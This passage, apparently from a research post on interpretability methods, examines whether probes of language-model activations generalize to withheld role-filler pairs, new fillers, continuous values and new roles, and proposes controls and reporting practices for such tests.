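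*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline for accuracy. It assumes that the model identifies every filler correctly, but guesses the positions of the $n$ fillers from withheld pairs and places the rest correctly. There are $n!$ possible arrangements of those $n$ fillers, so the guess is right with probability $1/n!$. With one withheld pair, the baseline is 100%, because only one position is left.

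If the 5,000 sequences are otherwise random, about 88% of them have exactly one withheld pair, and the baseline averages 93.5%, compared with 94.0% for the six networks. The baseline is generous because it assumes perfect knowledge of which numbers are present, yet the simple RNNs still score higher. For the GRUs, the accuracies alone do not show that the TPE reused a number's vector in a new position.

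Zhang and McCoy also withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects in sentences like "the actor will see the chef". Across three sentence-embedding models, the average $R^2$ was 0.973 on sentences with only familiar noun-role pairs and 0.951 on the 5,145 sentences with at least one withheld pair. All but 245 of those 5,145 had only one withheld pair. A model with an unrelated vector for each pair could hardly do this well, unless subjects and objects account for very little of the variance.

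An additive model, which represents each pair as the sum of a filler vector and a role vector, might also have a high $R^2$ on withheld pairs. It would if a noun changes the embedding in nearly the same way as subject and as object. But its prediction for a sentence depends only on which words the sentence contains, so it predicts the same embedding for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". A better test would be to predict the difference between the embeddings of a sentence and its reversal, for which the additive model always predicts zero.

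Another problem is that these TPEs had more dimensions than fillers and roles, so they did not have to share structure between pairs. Their success on withheld pairs depended on which of many equally good solutions training found.

McCoy and colleagues address both problems. They describe how a TPE with vectors this large can learn an independent vector for every pair, and they add a penalty that pushes whole dimensions of the role and filler vectors to zero. For activations from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, this raised accuracy on examples with five withheld pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The $1/n!$ baseline for five pairs is 0.8%. (These are the validation results they used to choose the strength of the penalty. The pairs in their final tests were different.)

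In the final tests, accuracy was well above the baseline in the middle layer of all seven language models. In the first layer, it was sometimes at or below the baseline. On six symbolic tasks with GPT-OSS, accuracy was above the baseline for all except arithmetic. In validation, arithmetic accuracy reached 43% with two withheld pairs, below the 50% baseline.

Their control experiment shows why accuracy on familiar pairs is not enough. They built two encoders with random, untrained weights and trained decoders that copied sequences from the encodings correctly more than 99% of the time. One encoder was a TPR, and the other gave each letter-position pair its own random vector. TPEs imitated both encoders well on familiar pairs, but on withheld pairs they imitated the TPR successfully and failed completely on the other encoder.

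This is much stronger evidence for shared fillers than any probe's accuracy on familiar pairs. The evidence comes from predicted activations rather than from probes, but if a TPE correctly predicts the activations for a withheld pair, the inverse that Zhang and McCoy use also gives a probe for that pair.

### New fillers

If *dog* never occurs in training, a random code for *dog* is nearly orthogonal to everything the encoder has learned to produce, so its score is noise, with the same distribution whether or not the sentence contains *dog*. If the probe learns its filler vectors, the vector for *dog* keeps its initial value.

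A probe can predict a filler it was not trained on only if the codes describe the filler's attributes. Suppose the two entries of each code mean "animal" and "large", so that *pen* is $(0,0)$, *dog* is $(1,0)$, *house* is $(0,1)$ and *elephant* is $(1,1)$. A probe trained on the first three words can learn to read both attributes. If it then reads $(1,1)$ from an activation, the nearest code is *elephant*, a word it was not trained on. Mark Palatucci and colleagues introduced this method in 2009 as zero-shot learning with semantic output codes, and used it to identify words from brain scans without any training scans for those words. Word embeddings, which place words with similar uses close together, can replace attributes chosen by hand.

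This doesn't require a VSA. Let $e_k$ be the embedding of filler $k$, and suppose we train an encoder by least squares to produce the sentence's TPR, $\sum_j r_j \otimes e_{k_j}$. Exact unbinding with role $j$ turns this target into $e_{k_j}$, the embedding of the word in that role. Because least squares is linear in its targets, the encoder followed by unbinding is identical to an ordinary regression from the activation to $e_{k_j}$. An analyst can therefore fit one such regression per role, choose the nearest embedding, and get the same answers for every new word.

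The candidates should include the training fillers as well as the new ones. Otherwise, the probe only has to distinguish the new words from each other, which is easier than recognizing that a word is new. A useful control is to shuffle the embeddings among all the words before training. The probe can still learn the training words if the embeddings are long enough, but its accuracy on new words should fall to chance. If it does not, something else is revealing the answer.

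### Continuous fillers

Numbers, dates and places have a natural order or distance, so a probe may be able to interpolate between the values it was trained on. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) introduces linear field probing for this purpose. A linear field probe assigns a direction to every point of a continuous domain, whereas an ordinary linear probe has one direction for one feature. In VSA terms, these directions are the effective linear probes for one role whose fillers form a continuum.

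Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, applied the idea to Llama 3.2. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and trained a softmax probe to read the distribution's mean from the activations. The means ranged from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Accuracy rose from 87% in the first layer to 99% in the last, and neighbouring means had similar probe directions. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 also worked somewhat on nearby pairs of means, but did worse on more distant pairs.

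They also report that one can interpolate the direction for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without retraining. Their evidence is the cosine between the interpolated and trained directions, not accuracy on a mean left out of training. The average of two directions can have a high cosine with the right one and still be useless in a classifier. Their probes have no constant terms, so the averaged direction gives a score halfway between the scores for 300 and 400, which can never be higher than both. (The kernel interpolation in their plot has a more complicated formula, but as written it reduces to the same average.) A longer vector in the same direction could score higher than both, but the cosine doesn't measure length.

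In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) learns the codes for continuous values together with the linear readouts. The method, called the Manifold Probe, searches for smooth functions of a value, such as a release year, that a linear map can predict from the activation. In Llama 2, Modell found several such functions for the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. After a suitable rotation, these functions roughly separate the decades.

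He trained on half of the works and tested on the other half. The training half has about 210 works per year on average, so this tests the probe on new works but not on new years. To test it on new fillers, an analyst could leave all works from a range of years, such as 1983 to 1987, out of training. The probe would still give a prediction for those years because the penalty on curvature makes the learned functions smooth.

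A probe can also fail on a new combination when every role-filler pair in it appeared in training. A bundle is a sum, so using one assumes that each role contributes to the activation independently of the others. Sarfati and colleagues tested this assumption with the mean and the standard deviation as the two roles. They fitted one curve for changes in the mean, with the standard deviation held at 100, and another for changes in the standard deviation, with the mean held at 500. Adding the two changes did not reproduce the average activations for other combinations. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the two parameters interact nonlinearly. Linear probes might still read each parameter correctly, but one would have to test them on the new combinations.

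### New roles

A probe can read a role that was missing from training only if a rule supplies that role's code. McCoy and colleagues mention continuous and recursive roles as possible extensions of their method, and both kinds of role have such a rule.

For continuous positions, a common choice is fractional power encoding. Each entry of the role vector for position $x$ is a complex number,

$$r(x)_n = e^{\mathrm{i}\theta_n x},$$

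with a random frequency $\theta_n$ for each entry. If the frequencies are uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the similarity between two positions a distance $\Delta$ apart is close to

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} e^{\mathrm{i}\theta\Delta}\,d\theta = \frac{\sin(\pi\Delta)}{\pi\Delta}.$$

Suppose an encoder learns by least squares from positions 1 to 6. Apart from crosstalk, its direction for a new position is a sum of the trained directions, weighted by these similarities. For position 2.5 and a given filler, the largest terms are

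$$0.64\,(w_2 + w_3) - 0.21\,(w_1 + w_4).$$

Every weight for position 7 is zero because the formula gives 0 at all whole-number distances. Position 7 has a code, but the probe has learned nothing about it. A narrower range of frequencies would make more distant positions similar, which would give position 7 a prediction but also mix the scores of the trained positions. An analyst could apply the same weights to six separately trained linear probes.

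Nested roles have the same limitation. Multiplying the unbinding matrices for left and right in the order of a path's steps gives a code for any path in a tree. But if the matrices are random permutations, the code for an untrained path is nearly orthogonal to the codes for the trained ones, so its score is noise. A probe with small learned matrices could make a real prediction for an untrained path, because training on short paths would determine the matrices.

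The trilinear Othello probe has a rule of this kind, because each square's role vector combines a row vector with a column vector. One could remove all labels for the square in row 3 and column 5, and learn its row and column vectors from other squares in that row and column. A meaningful test requires smaller row and column vectors, because the full-dimensional probe need not predict anything about the missing square.

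### Setting up the test

The analyst has to split the data into training and test sets by role-filler pair. If the analyst splits the examples at random, nearly every pair in the test set also occurs in training. The training set must exclude all examples with a withheld pair, but it must still include that pair's role and filler, each in other pairs.

Withholding a pair is harder when the right roles are uncertain. For example, McCoy and colleagues consider withholding *doctor* as the subject but allowing it in a phrase after the subject. The subject and a noun in that phrase can occupy the same position in the word order, so if the network partly encodes word order, the training data still contains information about the withheld pair. They therefore use sentences with a fixed template, so that they withhold the same thing under every reasonable choice of roles. For letter sequences, they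 withhold each letter from a position counted from the left and from the matching position counted from the right.

The test should also withhold several fillers per role, because a single withheld filler can be identified by elimination. Suppose each filler has its own yes-or-no classifier, and only *dog* is missing from training for the object role. When the object is a dog, all the trained classifiers may give negative scores, so the untrained *dog* classifier's score of 0 is the highest. With ten withheld fillers, the ten untrained classifiers would tie at 0.

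A softmax creates the opposite problem. When another filler is correct, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a filler's score is that filler's predicted probability, which is positive, so training lowers the score. A withheld filler is never the correct answer for its withheld role, so every training example pushes that pair's score down. In a factorized probe, this can also distort the filler's vector, which the other roles use. Zhang and McCoy noticed a similar downward push when they trained sparse autoencoders with cross-entropy.

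An ordinary softmax probe learns to give a low score to any filler it never sees in a role. In Othello, for example, the four centre squares are never empty, so the probe learns to score "empty" low there, even though no activation could show how the network would represent an empty centre square. Leaving the withheld fillers out of that role's softmax during training, and putting them back for the test, avoids this problem. Such masking isn't possible when training on hypervector targets, because the loss compares whole hypervectors rather than the scores of individual role-filler pairs.

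All probes should have the same inputs, and the analyst should tune the regularization of each one separately. Since the penalty made the difference between 0% and 90% for McCoy and colleagues, the pairs used for tuning must be different from the pairs in the final test. Probes with a bottleneck should also have matching widths. The following comparisons help to explain a good result on withheld pairs:

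| Probe | Expected result on withheld pairs |
|---|---|
| Separate linear probes, with masking | no better than elimination allows |
| Low-rank stack of the same width | no better than elimination allows |
| One linear probe used for every role | good only if the role makes no difference |
| Factorized probe, with fillers renamed at random in each role | near chance |
| Separate linear probes trained on all pairs | approximate upper limit |

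The probe with renamed fillers is a particularly useful control. If *dog* keeps its label as the subject but is labeled *chair* as the object, separate linear probes work exactly as well as before, but each shared filler vector now has to represent different fillers in different roles. If a factorized probe still predicts withheld pairs, its accuracy must come from something other than fillers being represented the same way across roles.

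The analyst should report accuracy separately for examples with one, two and more withheld pairs, with the chance level for each. The report should also include how often the probe predicts a withheld filler that is absent, since a probe that predicts *dog* too often can still detect every dog that is present. For random codes, the analyst should repeat the test with several codebooks and report the spread of the crosstalk, because one favorable codebook can make a probe appear to generalize.
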